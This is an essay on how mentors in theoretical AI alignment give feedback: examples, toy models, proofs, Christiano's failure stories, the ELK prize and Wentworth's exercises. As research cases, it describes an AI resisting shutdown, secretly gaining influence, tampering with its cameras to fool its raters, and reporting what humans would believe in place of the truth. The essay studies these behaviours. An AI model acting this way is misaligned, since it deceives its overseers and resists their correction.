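# Proofs, formal statements and worked examples as feedback in mentoring theoretical AI alignment research

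## What mentors in alignment theory ask for, and why

Alignment theory uses argument and mathematics to study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Agent foundations is the part that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals, world models (an agent's internal picture of its surroundings) and optimization. The field is small. *Theory*, a page of a 2025 survey of technical AI safety, lists ten papers under agent foundations. Newcomers learn the work much as in other mathematical subjects, by bringing half-formed ideas to someone more experienced and answering their questions.

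In most of machine learning, the obvious way to test an idea is to have a junior researcher train a small model and measure what happens. Correction that comes from observing real systems in this way is called empirical feedback. Supervisors in alignment theory often have no such experiment to assign.

Sometimes the reason is that the systems of interest do not exist yet. Alex Altair leads Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations. As Altair explains in *Agent foundations* (2025), he cannot experiment on powerful agents because there are none, building one to find out would be too dangerous, and current models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. (One reader replied at length that theory without experiments loses touch with reality.)

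In other cases the question is what a concept means. If two people disagree about whether a thermostat wants the room to be warm, measuring the thermostat will not help them. Altair thinks most of his questions are like this. He believes he already has the information but doesn't understand it. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* makes the same point about the whole field, where researchers share a cluster of problems but haven't agreed on concepts or methods. Many of Dovetail's projects therefore consist of finding a definition. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* adds that such problems lack well-defined success criteria.

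That leaves the mentor with internal checks, which test an idea without new data about the world. Mentors mostly ask for a concrete example, a formal statement, a toy model and a proof attempt, which tend to come in roughly that order. Nobody can prove things about a notion before formalizing it, and formalizing it is hard without an example, as a commenter on *What does optimization mean again* observed on the forum LessWrong.

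### The requests, tried on one claim

Dovetail says it hopes to turn many informal, conceptual arguments about AI risk into theorems. A typical argument of this kind is that an agent that wants anything will resist being switched off.

When the mentor asks for a concrete example, the mentee has to name an agent, a goal, a switch and an order of events. Say a warehouse robot has the goal of shelving twenty boxes by six o'clock. At five, with twelve boxes shelved, a supervisor walks towards the switch. To resist, the robot must have some representation of what the switch does and an available action that stops the supervisor. The original claim mentions neither. Looking for cases can also turn up a counterexample. If the robot's goal is a full battery by evening, switching it off helps, so "anything" is too strong. If the mentee can't think of any case, they probably don't yet have a clear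 idea behind the phrase. If a case works only under extra conditions, those conditions are candidates for assumptions.

A formal statement has to define its terms and cover every case. "Wants anything" might mean that the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. "Resists" might mean choosing an action that lowers the probability of ending up off. The claim then becomes that, for every utility function, the best action lowers that probability. This is false, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes all actions equally good. The mentee can weaken the claim to "most utility functions", but must then explain how to count them. Or the mentee can define wanting as a tendency to stay in operation, which makes the claim trivially true. Either failure is informative because it separates several claims that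 the English sentence had combined.

A toy model is a small mathematical system with only the features that seem to matter. Suppose the agent makes one choice. If it allows the switch, the outcome is O. If it blocks the switch, it can pick any one of *n* other outcomes. The utilities of all *n* + 1 outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent blocks unless O has the highest utility, which by symmetry has probability 1/(*n* + 1), so it blocks with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). When *n* is 99, that is 99% of the time. When *n* is 1, it is half the time, and the agent has no tendency to resist. A mentee who expected merely having preferences to make the agent resist has learned that, in this model, the tendency to resist comes from the number of options that blocking leaves open.

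A toy model fails when the expected behaviour does not appear, or appears only because the modeller put it there. Someone could fairly object that this model builds in its result by treating "off" as a single outcome. But it has so few parts that it is easy to find the one responsible. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair writes that at some point someone has to convert informal arguments of this type into formal counting arguments, and the calculation is a small instance of that.

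The last request is for a proof attempt. The mentee might reason that an agent that stays on has more outcomes to choose from, that the best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of a smaller one, and that blocking is therefore never the worse choice. The second step holds only if the larger set contains the smaller one, which fails in the toy model because an agent that has blocked the switch can no longer reach O. If the mentee adds the assumption that the agent can still switch itself off later, the step holds for every utility function, with a tie when O is the favourite. The mentee has now identified a missing premise and can ask whether real systems satisfy it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) proves a related claim using a similar containment. In its example, one branch of a decision problem contains a copy of the other, and more reward functions (rules that score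 each state) have optimal policies that enter the larger branch than the smaller.

A fifth, weaker check is the written explainer, in which the mentee explains somebody else's result to a newcomer. Altair assigns these to his fellows. His *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) argues that researchers starting a project are already working through unfamiliar papers, and that writing down their understanding will "crisply show the bounds" of it. They can then decide whether to push further in that area. Altair also thinks that most research is badly explained and that fellows need practice explaining before they have results of their own to write up.

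One of the group's explainers, listed in Dovetail's *Our Writings*, is about the Internal Model Principle, a result in control theory. People often state it in one sentence, that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment, and the fellow who wrote the explainer remarks that every word of that sentence needs a footnote. Writing an explainer can expose missing qualifications like these, but it is a weaker check than writing a proof, because a writer can skip a step in prose without noticing, whereas a missing step makes a proof invalid. A mentee could write a readable account of why agents resist shutdown and never find out that it relied on the agent's being able to switch itself off later. Explainers also take a long time, and Altair concedes that they may come at the expense of new results.

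### Where the mentoring happens

Much of this mentoring takes place in short fellowships. MATS, an AI safety mentorship programme, groups fellows into streams, each under a mentor who publishes research directions in advance. MATS's *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*, the page for a stream outside theory, is an example. The 2026 PIBBSS summer fellowship included a stream on learning-theoretic alignment, whose mentor expected applicants to have already proved original theorems. Fellows in that stream choose from the mentor's list of projects. A typical project is to write a more detailed or rigorous explanation of an existing idea than any yet written, possibly proving some basic results.

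Research groups and doctoral supervisors make the same requests over a longer period. A doctoral supervisor can let a student spend most of a year on a definition that turns out to be useless, but a fellowship mentor with ten weeks needs ways to detect a bad idea within days.

### The Dovetail fellowship

Dovetail is the best-documented case, because Altair published an unusually frank account of its first cohort. Dovetail lists him as a former MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) fellow, MATS scholar and research lead at AI Safety Camp, a part-time volunteer programme. He advertised the fellowship in September 2024. Fourteen people applied, and he interviewed four and accepted three. A participant from his earlier AI Safety Camp project became the fourth fellow. Some of those he turned down knew too little mathematics, and others knew so much that he did not think he could help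 them.

Altair paid the fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 of a $60,000 grant on their pay, for roughly 1,000 hours of research. The fellows spent most of the first three months learning the background, as had happened at AI Safety Camp. They produced four explainers, two posts with small original results, and two opinion posts that nobody had yet formalized. They wrote no papers. Altair explained that the group did not really have any results yet, evidently not counting the two small ones. He extended the fellowship by four months.

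Other programmes of the same length do produce papers, and Altair thinks this is because most of their projects have an empirical core. Participants form a hypothesis, train a small model, run an experiment and analyse it within three months, which often makes a coherent paper even when the result is unexpected. Other projects, he thinks, are led by someone like a professor with a running lab, who can easily spin off small projects. The point about empirical work seems right, and it matters for mentoring because a definition that does not work, unlike an experiment with an unexpected result, usually leaves nothing to publish. The mentee therefore has to work out what they learned from it in conversation with the mentor.

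Altair also partly blames himself. He reports that he had not produced a result in three years of research and could not keep up with the technical detail of four people's projects. He let the fellows choose what interested them most, so all four worked on different things, collaborated less and got less help from him. He wishes he had asked them to present their projects to each other a few weeks in.

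For the next round, in September 2025, Dovetail had funding from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Altair and Alfred Harwood led the group. Fellowships were for ten weeks, extendable to a year for some fellows, with two to five meetings a week and regular one-to-one check-ins. According to the call for applications, getting up to speed takes about six weeks and results usually take more than ten, but fellows still had to produce some kind of write-up at the end. Applicants who passed two interviews received £200 to write a detailed project proposal, then spent an hour going through it with the leaders.

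The suggested projects show what a theory mentor considers a manageable task. They included extending a theorem in information theory from a single time step to several, writing an explainer of a theorem about dynamical systems, and adapting a result by Richens and colleagues about agents and world models. Another was to make progress on formalizing the "fragility of value", the idea that optimizing hard for a slightly wrong version of human values leads to a terrible outcome. According to the call, almost all the ideas were "pre-mathematical", so the work would start with translating them into mathematics.

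The cohort started in November 2025, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five closing talks between 31 January and 17 February 2026. This time there was a paper within about three months. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues, who had proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can approximately reconstruct its environment just by asking which actions it would take. Their proof assumed that the agent never randomizes and that it sees the full state of the world. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, though the reconstruction is less accurate when the agent randomizes. He also showed that a much smaller family of goals is enough. It probably helped that he began with a formal statement and a working proof,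 so he could immediately ask which assumptions the proof needed.

Winter Cross, another fellow, instead built a toy model in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026) to study when good behaviour implies anything about a system's internal structure. The model represents policies as finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A policy that only looks up its actions in a finite table runs out of entries as the environment grows, and then does no better than always repeating one default action. So a policy whose success grows faster than that of every such default cannot be a lookup table, and Cross proved that its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops. Cross acknowledges that a policy with this structure may still be far from an agent.

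In 2026 Dovetail recruited again, for ten weeks of work ending by mid-August. The work paid £30 an hour and was open only to people based in the UK. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) shared the advertisement with mathematicians in an April bulletin, and applicants needed no experience of AI safety.

The fragility-of-value project took longer than Cifuentes's. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, including Harwood, 2026) is dated 24 August, about nine months after the cohort began. It contains a concrete example, formal definitions, a small finite model and proofs. In the finite model, developers release an agent once they know that its values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of the possible states of the world. If humans do not rate all states alike and rate none as perfect, an agent whose optimization drives human value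 to its minimum can pass this test exactly when the test allows the values to differ on at least one state, which means β is at least one divided by the number of states.

The worked example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four states. The agent's ratings match the human ones on three of them. In the fourth, both trains turn and crash. The humans rate this state 0 and the agent rates it 1, so an agent that optimizes hard enough will cause the crash. Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* says that no theorem answers a closely related question: how good or bad the future is likely to be under a powerful agent with slightly wrong values. The finite model covers part of that question by showing when such an agent can pass the test, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

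## Asking for a concrete example and a story of failure

A mentee asked for a concrete example rarely starts with one as definite as the railway junction, whose two trains and two switches can be written out in full. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who taught a MATS stream in 2022, had his participants practise in pairs, using an exercise from his *MATS Models* (2022). One partner reads the abstract of an unfamiliar technical paper, stopping after each sentence to sketch a specific case of what it might mean. The other complains that the case is too vague. They then do the same with an abstract argument. Wentworth tells the second partner to overdo the complaints, because almost nobody complains enough.

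Once the mentee has named a case, they fill in details until something goes wrong. Wentworth uses a party to illustrate his claim that a system that steers the world into a narrow set of outcomes must take actions that "point in the same direction". To get ten people into one room on one night, the host sends them all the same time and place. If half the invitations differ, the party fails.

The mentee can now deliberately look for a counterexample to the claim. Suppose five of the guests always arrive an hour late. A sensible host tells them seven o'clock and tells the others eight, and the party works because the invitations differ. So the actions need to fit together given how the guests will behave, even if they don't match, and the mentee must explain what "fit together" means.

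The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Wentworth quotes, described building up a concrete example in his head as mathematicians told him the conditions of a theorem. He imagined an object that met each condition, and if the conclusion was false for that object, he told them the theorem was false.

In Wentworth's workshops, the questioner asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but doesn't supply examples or suggest fixes. Wentworth thinks vague ideas are easy to overwrite by accident. A mentor who fills in the details may end up testing their own idea.

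### Alternating between an algorithm and its failure

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, built a complete research method around searching for cases where an idea fails. *My research methodology* (2021) aims to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for avoiding this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalize. Christiano wants a training algorithm that works regardless, so he considers the worst case. He thinks of a plausible alignment algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm. He also rejects it if it could not compete with ordinary, unsafe training.

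His first example is an AI that learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't see, then using it to feed the cameras a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. The search picks one of those plans. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

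His next step depends on where he is stuck. If he can't find a failure story, he makes the algorithm more detailed, which makes it easier to attack. If every algorithm looks doomed and he can't think of a new one, he makes the failure stories more detailed to check whether they are coherent, or tries to combine them into an argument that alignment is impossible. An algorithm that survives these attacks once it is precise should then be implemented and tested experimentally. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If no such algorithm exists, he hopes at least to find a simple hard case that shows why.

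Christiano expects looking for a story of failure to be faster than studying real systems because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm can fail than to work out what it does in practice. He can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to succeed in those too. A commenter objected that accepting an algorithm means ruling out every plausible story of failure, which probably requires understanding its behaviour anyway. That seems right about accepting an algorithm, but most proposals are rejected before that stage.

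Adding detail can also refute the failure story. In the camera example, Christiano suggests specifying how the AI fools people (perhaps it changes some configuration files and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker) and what it gains by corrupting the cameras. Either the details fit together or the storyteller finds that the story depends on something impossible.

This happened with his story about imitative generalization, a proposal for dealing with AI systems whose picture of the world people can't understand. Ordinary training accepts any model that predicts the data well. Imitative generalization searches only among models that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. It looks for one that they find plausible and can use to predict data such as the next pixel of a video. People could then use the same model to work out whether someone has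 hacked the camera.

In the failure story, the AI models the world at the level of atoms and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating the atoms. The training data sits on a computer that is part of the simulated world, so the AI can read the data directly off the simulation without learning how atoms relate to anything people care about. A model that lets people predict the video must then contain all the atomic facts. Adding facts about how atoms make up people or cameras would make the model more complicated, and therefore less probable at the outset, without improving its predictions, so the search leaves those facts out. People get excellent predictions but still can't tell whether the camera shows what is really happening.

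Christiano examined the story and found it inconsistent. The computer that runs the simulation is itself part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. In his repaired version, the AI has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or alien. Nothing in the search favors keeping a translation into human concepts in this version either. He thought it could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

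The repaired story is less specific than the original, so it may have survived partly because it has fewer details to check. A mentor would want to know what the alien concepts are and how the AI uses them. Christiano and two colleagues gave a more specific version at the end of the year.

### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the worry about hacked cameras into a puzzle that outsiders could attempt. An AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and the AI carries out the actions that look best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one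 has been stolen.

If the predictor forecasts the faked footage correctly, it must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The task is to train an extra component, the "reporter", to read the predictor's internal state and answer honestly when asked whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues test such strategies in a game between a builder, who proposes them, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which they fail. The breaker specifies only the details that matter. Here the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people each represent the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and arrows with probabilities for how each variable depends on others.

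An honest reporter, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. A bad reporter, the "human simulator", gives the answer a person would believe after watching the predicted video. The training examples can't distinguish the two because they agree whenever people can tell what happened and differ only when the AI finds a way to fool people. The builder can reply that the scenario is implausible and ask for more details. To win, the breaker has to argue that the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong and that the model understands the question and knows better.

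The repaired story about alien concepts comes up again in a later round. The Bayes net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the video but still not be able to answer the question.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to play builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022; ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) set out the rules and listed nine features that a difficult test case could have. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if the breaker needed to add something new to defeat it. The organisers offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea they had not considered. They also wanted to teach people the method, and encouraged entrants to ask "dumb" questions.

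The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, none of which won the $50,000 prize. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Sam Marks, one of the winners, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, by penalizing it if its answers change a lot when the world changes a little. Imagine a robber who makes ten attempts to put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record it going up. Little has changed between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, while a human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then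 reports it safe. The simplest way to measure a change in the world is by the change in the predictor's internal state.

The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can make it describe a very different world. An honest reporter then has to make large jumps, so the penalty can favour the human simulator. The Center also considered making the predictor's description smoother. But a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later, so even a smooth description of the present can lead to jumps.

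Marks won a prize because none of the listed counterexamples defeated his idea. Entrants who suggested rewarding reporters for more varied answers got honourable mentions at most, because the Center had already listed a counterexample in which the reporter varies its answers by picking at random among the worlds that fit the video.

The list worked as feedback because entrants could test an idea against it before submitting. The prize figures don't measure how much anyone learned, and some winners were not newcomers. One winner was Holden Karnofsky, whom the original report thanks for discussions. His *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) invited others to join him in playing the "ELK game". Most submissions explored approaches the Alignment Research Center had already considered. Sixteen of the winning entries were versions of one idea, training a reporter whose answers are useful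 to a second AI. That is a modest result for research, but a mentor might find it encouraging that people working separately reached the same ideas as the specialists. The long report they all started from may have led them to those ideas.

### The alignment game tree

Wentworth taught a broader version of the same game at MATS. Participants listed strategies for alignment, how each one fails, how to patch the failure, how the patch fails, and so on. In summer 2022, about fifteen people wrote a single tree of these as a nested list in a shared document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

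A later cohort worked in groups of two or three, according to a participant's account, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. One person proposed as many strategies as possible and the others objected, aiming for breadth over depth. In *Alignment Game Tree*, a document in this format, the first proposal is to let a model learn human values from the world as it is, then train a second model on the result. The first objection is that nobody would know whether the training had worked.

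In the fifth week the participants returned to the tree to look for failures that kept appearing under different proposals, which was the main purpose of the exercise. Wentworth believes that most newcomers waste years on dead ends, and that they can find the central problems by looking at the recurring failures. As evidence he points out that Christiano arrived at the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones within months of adopting his method, after years on approaches Wentworth considers dead ends. Wentworth and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, reached essentially the same problem by other routes. This agreement gives Wentworth's view some support, but three people in such a small field are hardly independent. The participants had also been told to look at lists of known obstacles before the second round, so they may have found only what they had just read.

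The participant also found that playing quickly requires already knowing the proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested looking them up during the game. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time. He doesn't know whether the workshops teach lasting skills.

People can also play alone. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* recommends the game as the best available approximation to the feedback that other scientists get from experiments. In its example, the builder argues that an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions, has no reason to act against anyone. The breaker asks what the oracle's owners will do with it. If a rival company builds an AI six months later that acts in the world, the oracle's safety will not have prevented a disaster. The builder might start the next round by answering that the oracle could warn its owners about the rival and advise them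 on how to persuade it to stop.

A commenter on the exercise suggests that a breaker who runs out of ideas imagine how an actual human would defeat the scheme. If that doesn't work, the breaker can imagine that the human has ten copies of themselves or thinks ten times as fast. This is good advice for mentees, who might otherwise write that a superintelligence "finds a way" without explaining how.

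### What research on worked examples adds

Education researchers have run many controlled studies of examples, but they use "worked example" more narrowly, to mean a problem presented with the steps of its solution. The worked-example effect is that novices learn more by studying such solutions than by solving the same problems themselves. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* summarizes the usual explanation, which is that searching for a solution uses up working memory the learner needs to understand the general pattern.

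*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 experimental and quasi-experimental studies. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations, which puts the average student who had worked examples ahead of about 68% of the comparison group if scores follow a bell curve. Correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two.

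This is awkward for the builder–breaker game, in which people study one failed proposal after another. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem-solving, and found a benefit of only 0.136 standard deviations. Erroneous examples helped more when learners received an explanation of the error or had to give one. But Barbieri and colleagues found that asking learners to explain worked examples to themselves reduced the benefit. A mentor who shows a mentee a failed proposal should probably explain the failure too, as the Center did in its contest results.

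The benefit of help can also reverse as learners improve. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners who knew little about a subject did better with more support, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and those who knew a lot did better with less, by about 0.4. These figures cover all kinds of instructional support, not only worked examples.

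The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in this research means knowledge of a narrow kind of task. Someone with a doctorate in mathematics could therefore be a novice at telling failure stories. The expertise reversal effect may also be weaker or absent where problems have fewer fixed rules. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites studies of legal and medical reasoning in which both novices and advanced learners benefited from examples. Alignment theory looks more like diagnosis than algebra in having few fixed rules, so even experienced mentees may benefit from examples for some time.

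These findings give a mentor some reason to show a newcomer a few complete rounds, including why each failure happened, before asking for an original one. They are limited evidence about a mentee who invents a case to test their own half-formed idea, because the studies in the mathematics meta-analysis ran from elementary school to university, where a teacher knows the answers and can test for them. Feynman's recollection is more relevant there, but it is one physicist's account of his own habits.

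### How plausible a story has to be

One complaint about the method is that "plausible story" is too vague a standard, because a breaker can always invent something strange that the builder can dismiss as far-fetched. Christiano concedes that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". In practice he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. The builder can do that by finding a contradiction, as with the computer that had to simulate itself, or by stating an assumption about the world that rules the story out, which other people can then dispute.

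Christiano also thinks that theoretical computer scientists work in a similar way. Someone designing an algorithm for graphs (networks of points and links) may start with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two links between them, and explain how the algorithm would fail there, usually without writing out the whole graph. They could write it out, though, whereas nobody can write out a whole world, and Christiano admits that this gives the theorist a firmer sense of what counts as a hard case. But he argues that people can usually make the relevant parts of a story exact. If the AI reasons by logical deduction, for example, they can specify the formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs. If nobody could make a counterexample more precise, Christiano and colleagues would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

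Cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and researchers only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learns nothing useful from an encrypted message. Commenting on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano answered that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems easily, and that the trouble is mostly that people don't prioritize security enough.

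The reply is convincing about how to conduct the argument, but a low bar for the plausibility of a failure story still rules out some algorithms that would have worked. Christiano accepts this because he wants an algorithm that is safe in every case. A mentor who adopts his standard should explain it beforehand. Otherwise, a mentee whose idea is rejected because of a very strange failure story may drop it when it might only have needed one more assumption.

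## Deciding when an idea is ready to be formalized

An idea can still be vague after several rounds of examples and failure stories. The mentor then has to decide whether the mentee should define it mathematically or keep working in words. If they wait too long, they keep arguing about what a phrase means, but if they formalize too soon, the mentee may spend half of a ten-week fellowship proving things about a definition that doesn't capture the idea.

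### Definitions that hold up under pressure

John Wentworth starts his case for formal definitions with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. In the story he uses to illustrate it, a Soviet nail factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. A powerful AI would optimize much harder than a factory manager, so Wentworth thinks a rough stand-in for "good", "goal" or "optimizer" won't be much use in alignment.

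Some definitions do hold up, and his example comes from secure electronics. Engineers worry that stray radio signals will give away a device's secrets, so they require zero correlation between the signal and the secret. But correlation only measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. Suppose the signal *X* is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the secret *Y* is *X*². The averages of *X* and *XY* are both zero, so the correlation is zero, but anyone who squares the signal still learns the secret.

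Wentworth would have the engineers require zero mutual information between the signal and the secret instead. Mutual information is the average number of bits it takes to communicate the secret, minus the number it takes if the receiver already has the signal. Here *Y* is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so communicating it takes one bit. Someone who has seen *X* needs no bits, so the mutual information is one bit. If it were zero, the signal and the secret would be statistically independent, and no calculation on the signal alone could improve a guess about the secret. This one requirement covers every such calculation, so the engineers don't have to add a new one for each trick they think of, as they do when they rely on correlation.

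Wentworth calls a formulation like this the "true name" of a concept. He first described it as "sufficiently precise" to survive heavy optimization. Scott Garrabrant replied that precision is not the important feature, because it is in one sense the opposite of generality, and true names are very general. He thought robustness was closer, but that it follows from having found the right concept and doesn't explain what makes the concept right. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust". The correction matters for mentors because a mentee who has made an idea precise may still have the wrong idea. Correlation, for example, is just as precise as mutual information.

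Readers found problems with mutual information as well. One pointed out that a signal can reveal nothing alone but a lot when combined with something else. Say the secret is a random bit, the device's power use is another, and the radio signal is 1 whenever the two differ. An eavesdropper who observes only the signal or only the power use learns nothing about the secret, but one who observes both can work it out. So the engineers have to apply the definition to everything the eavesdropper can observe, taken together.

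Another reader pointed out an error in the other direction. If someone scrambles two closely related numbers with a strong cryptographic function, the results share a lot of mutual information, but nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find the link. The definition of semantic security handles this by limiting the eavesdropper's computing power. The reader recommended keeping track of which way a definition errs, which is a good habit to teach because a definition that sometimes classifies a safe system as unsafe may be acceptable when the reverse is not.

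A third objection was that nobody can confirm from finite data that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth answered that errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. If a proxy is never more than ε away from the true value, choosing the option with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε. The nail factory went wrong because the number of nails no longer had any relation to their usefulness.

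The reply works for any definition that is approximately right everywhere, but it does not show that "goal" or "human values" has such a definition. Wentworth's critics suspect that human values are too messy to have one. He thinks people often mistake their own confusion for messiness in the world, as he did when he began studying biology. He also accepts that people sometimes succeed without a definition. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people have got ciphers wrong many times, and without a definition they couldn't easily tell which parts of a cipher mattered.

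### Formalizing too soon

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, knows why formalizing early is attractive. A researcher makes an argument that seems clear, but it fails when a colleague questions its terms. The researcher can't say exactly why it failed, and remembers that proofs were much easier to check. So they start again with equations, which feel more like real work.

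Shimi thinks this can lead a researcher to hurriedly invent a definition and then study it instead of the original idea. A definition can be valid but useless. In an example from computer science, *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) calls a prime *p* special if *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are also prime. One of these three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3, and there would be no point in proving theorems about special primes. In alignment theory it can take months to discover that a definition is this useless.

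Shimi admits that he fell into this trap in his own work on goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal. One of his formulas measures how badly a goal explains what a system does. At each step, it subtracts the value of the action the system chose from the value of the best available action, then divides the difference by the value of the best action. It then averages the results over all the steps.

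Wentworth asked why Shimi had chosen this formula. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, the formula gives 0.2. Adding 90 to every action's value doesn't change the actions' ranking or the differences between their values, but the two values become 100 and 98, and the formula gives 0.02. The goal now appears to explain the behaviour much better, although neither has changed.

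Shimi had also called his measures "sufficient statistics", which implies that they contain all the relevant information. After a private conversation with Wentworth, he agreed that he had not shown this. He compared the intuitive requirements for a concept to a set of equations. If many formulas satisfy them, presenting one as the only solution is misleading. Wentworth's demand for true names is also an argument against hurrying to formalize, because an arbitrarily chosen formula is just another proxy.

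Researchers who don't get attached to a definition can still judge it by the wrong standards. Mathematicians like elegance and generality, but an elegant definition may leave out a crucial detail, and a mentee can waste weeks extending a definition to kinds of spaces that never come up in the problem. Shimi has found that graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis are enough for most of this work. He mentions one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, an approach to reasoning under uncertainty that uses much more advanced mathematics. He worries that newcomers who see the usual mathematical standards will think they need years more study before they can contribute.

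### What to do before choosing a definition

Garrabrant usually refuses to formalize an idea for some time. He generalizes and looks for common patterns, much as mathematicians do, but leaves his ideas vague until they stop changing. This helps because vague ideas are easy to change, while people tend to defend a definition once they have one.

The mentee can list clear cases that the concept should include and others that it should exclude. For goal-directedness, an average chess player is a case to include, because they are trying to win even though they often play badly. The list should come before the definition, because a mentee who already has a definition will be tempted to choose cases that it handles.

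Wentworth recommends that the mentee start with one application of the concept, work out what that application needs, and then do the same for others. Wentworth generally doesn't expect to understand a concept properly with fewer than three applications, and compares the process to locating a point on a map from several directions. Some requirements are easy to notice in one application but very hard to notice in the rest.

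Shimi originally rejected this approach. He reasoned that arguments about AI risk depend on the intuitive idea of a goal, so researchers should clarify the intuition first. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* he writes that he was wrong. By ignoring applications, he had gone on long tangents with no way to check whether they were relevant, and had missed several promising lines of research. He then worked through four applications.

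Many arguments about AI risk include the claim that most goals lead a system to protect itself and acquire resources. Shimi concluded that a system with little goal-directedness should not have these tendencies. This requirement alone is too easy to meet, because someone could call every system highly goal-directed.

Another group of arguments concerns AI systems that training has turned into optimizers with goals of their own. Shimi wanted those arguments to apply to every goal-directed system. Calling no system goal-directed would meet that requirement. But the two requirements together rule out both empty answers, which is a good reason to consider more than one application.

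The other two applications narrow the concept further. Theorists often assume that an agent with a goal always takes the best possible action, but real systems rarely do, so the definition has to include merely competent ones. Finally, Shimi wanted a system that acts to win a person's approval to count as less goal-directed than one that maximizes something. He shared this intuition with other researchers but could not yet justify it.

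Shimi also suggests building several models that contradict each other. The conclusion about resisting shutdown, for example, depended on whether an agent that blocks the switch can still turn itself off later. A mentee with both models has to ask which is closer to real systems, and is less likely to become attached to either.

This may seem to conflict with Garrabrant's advice to stay informal. In a discussion of agent foundations, one commenter argued that people can "doodle in math" as physicists and economists do, using equations as rough sketches. Another worried that anyone who stumbles on a model will look for reasons to believe it. Both seem to me to describe accurately how people work, and having several models at once reduces the risk of favoring one just because it was found first.

 

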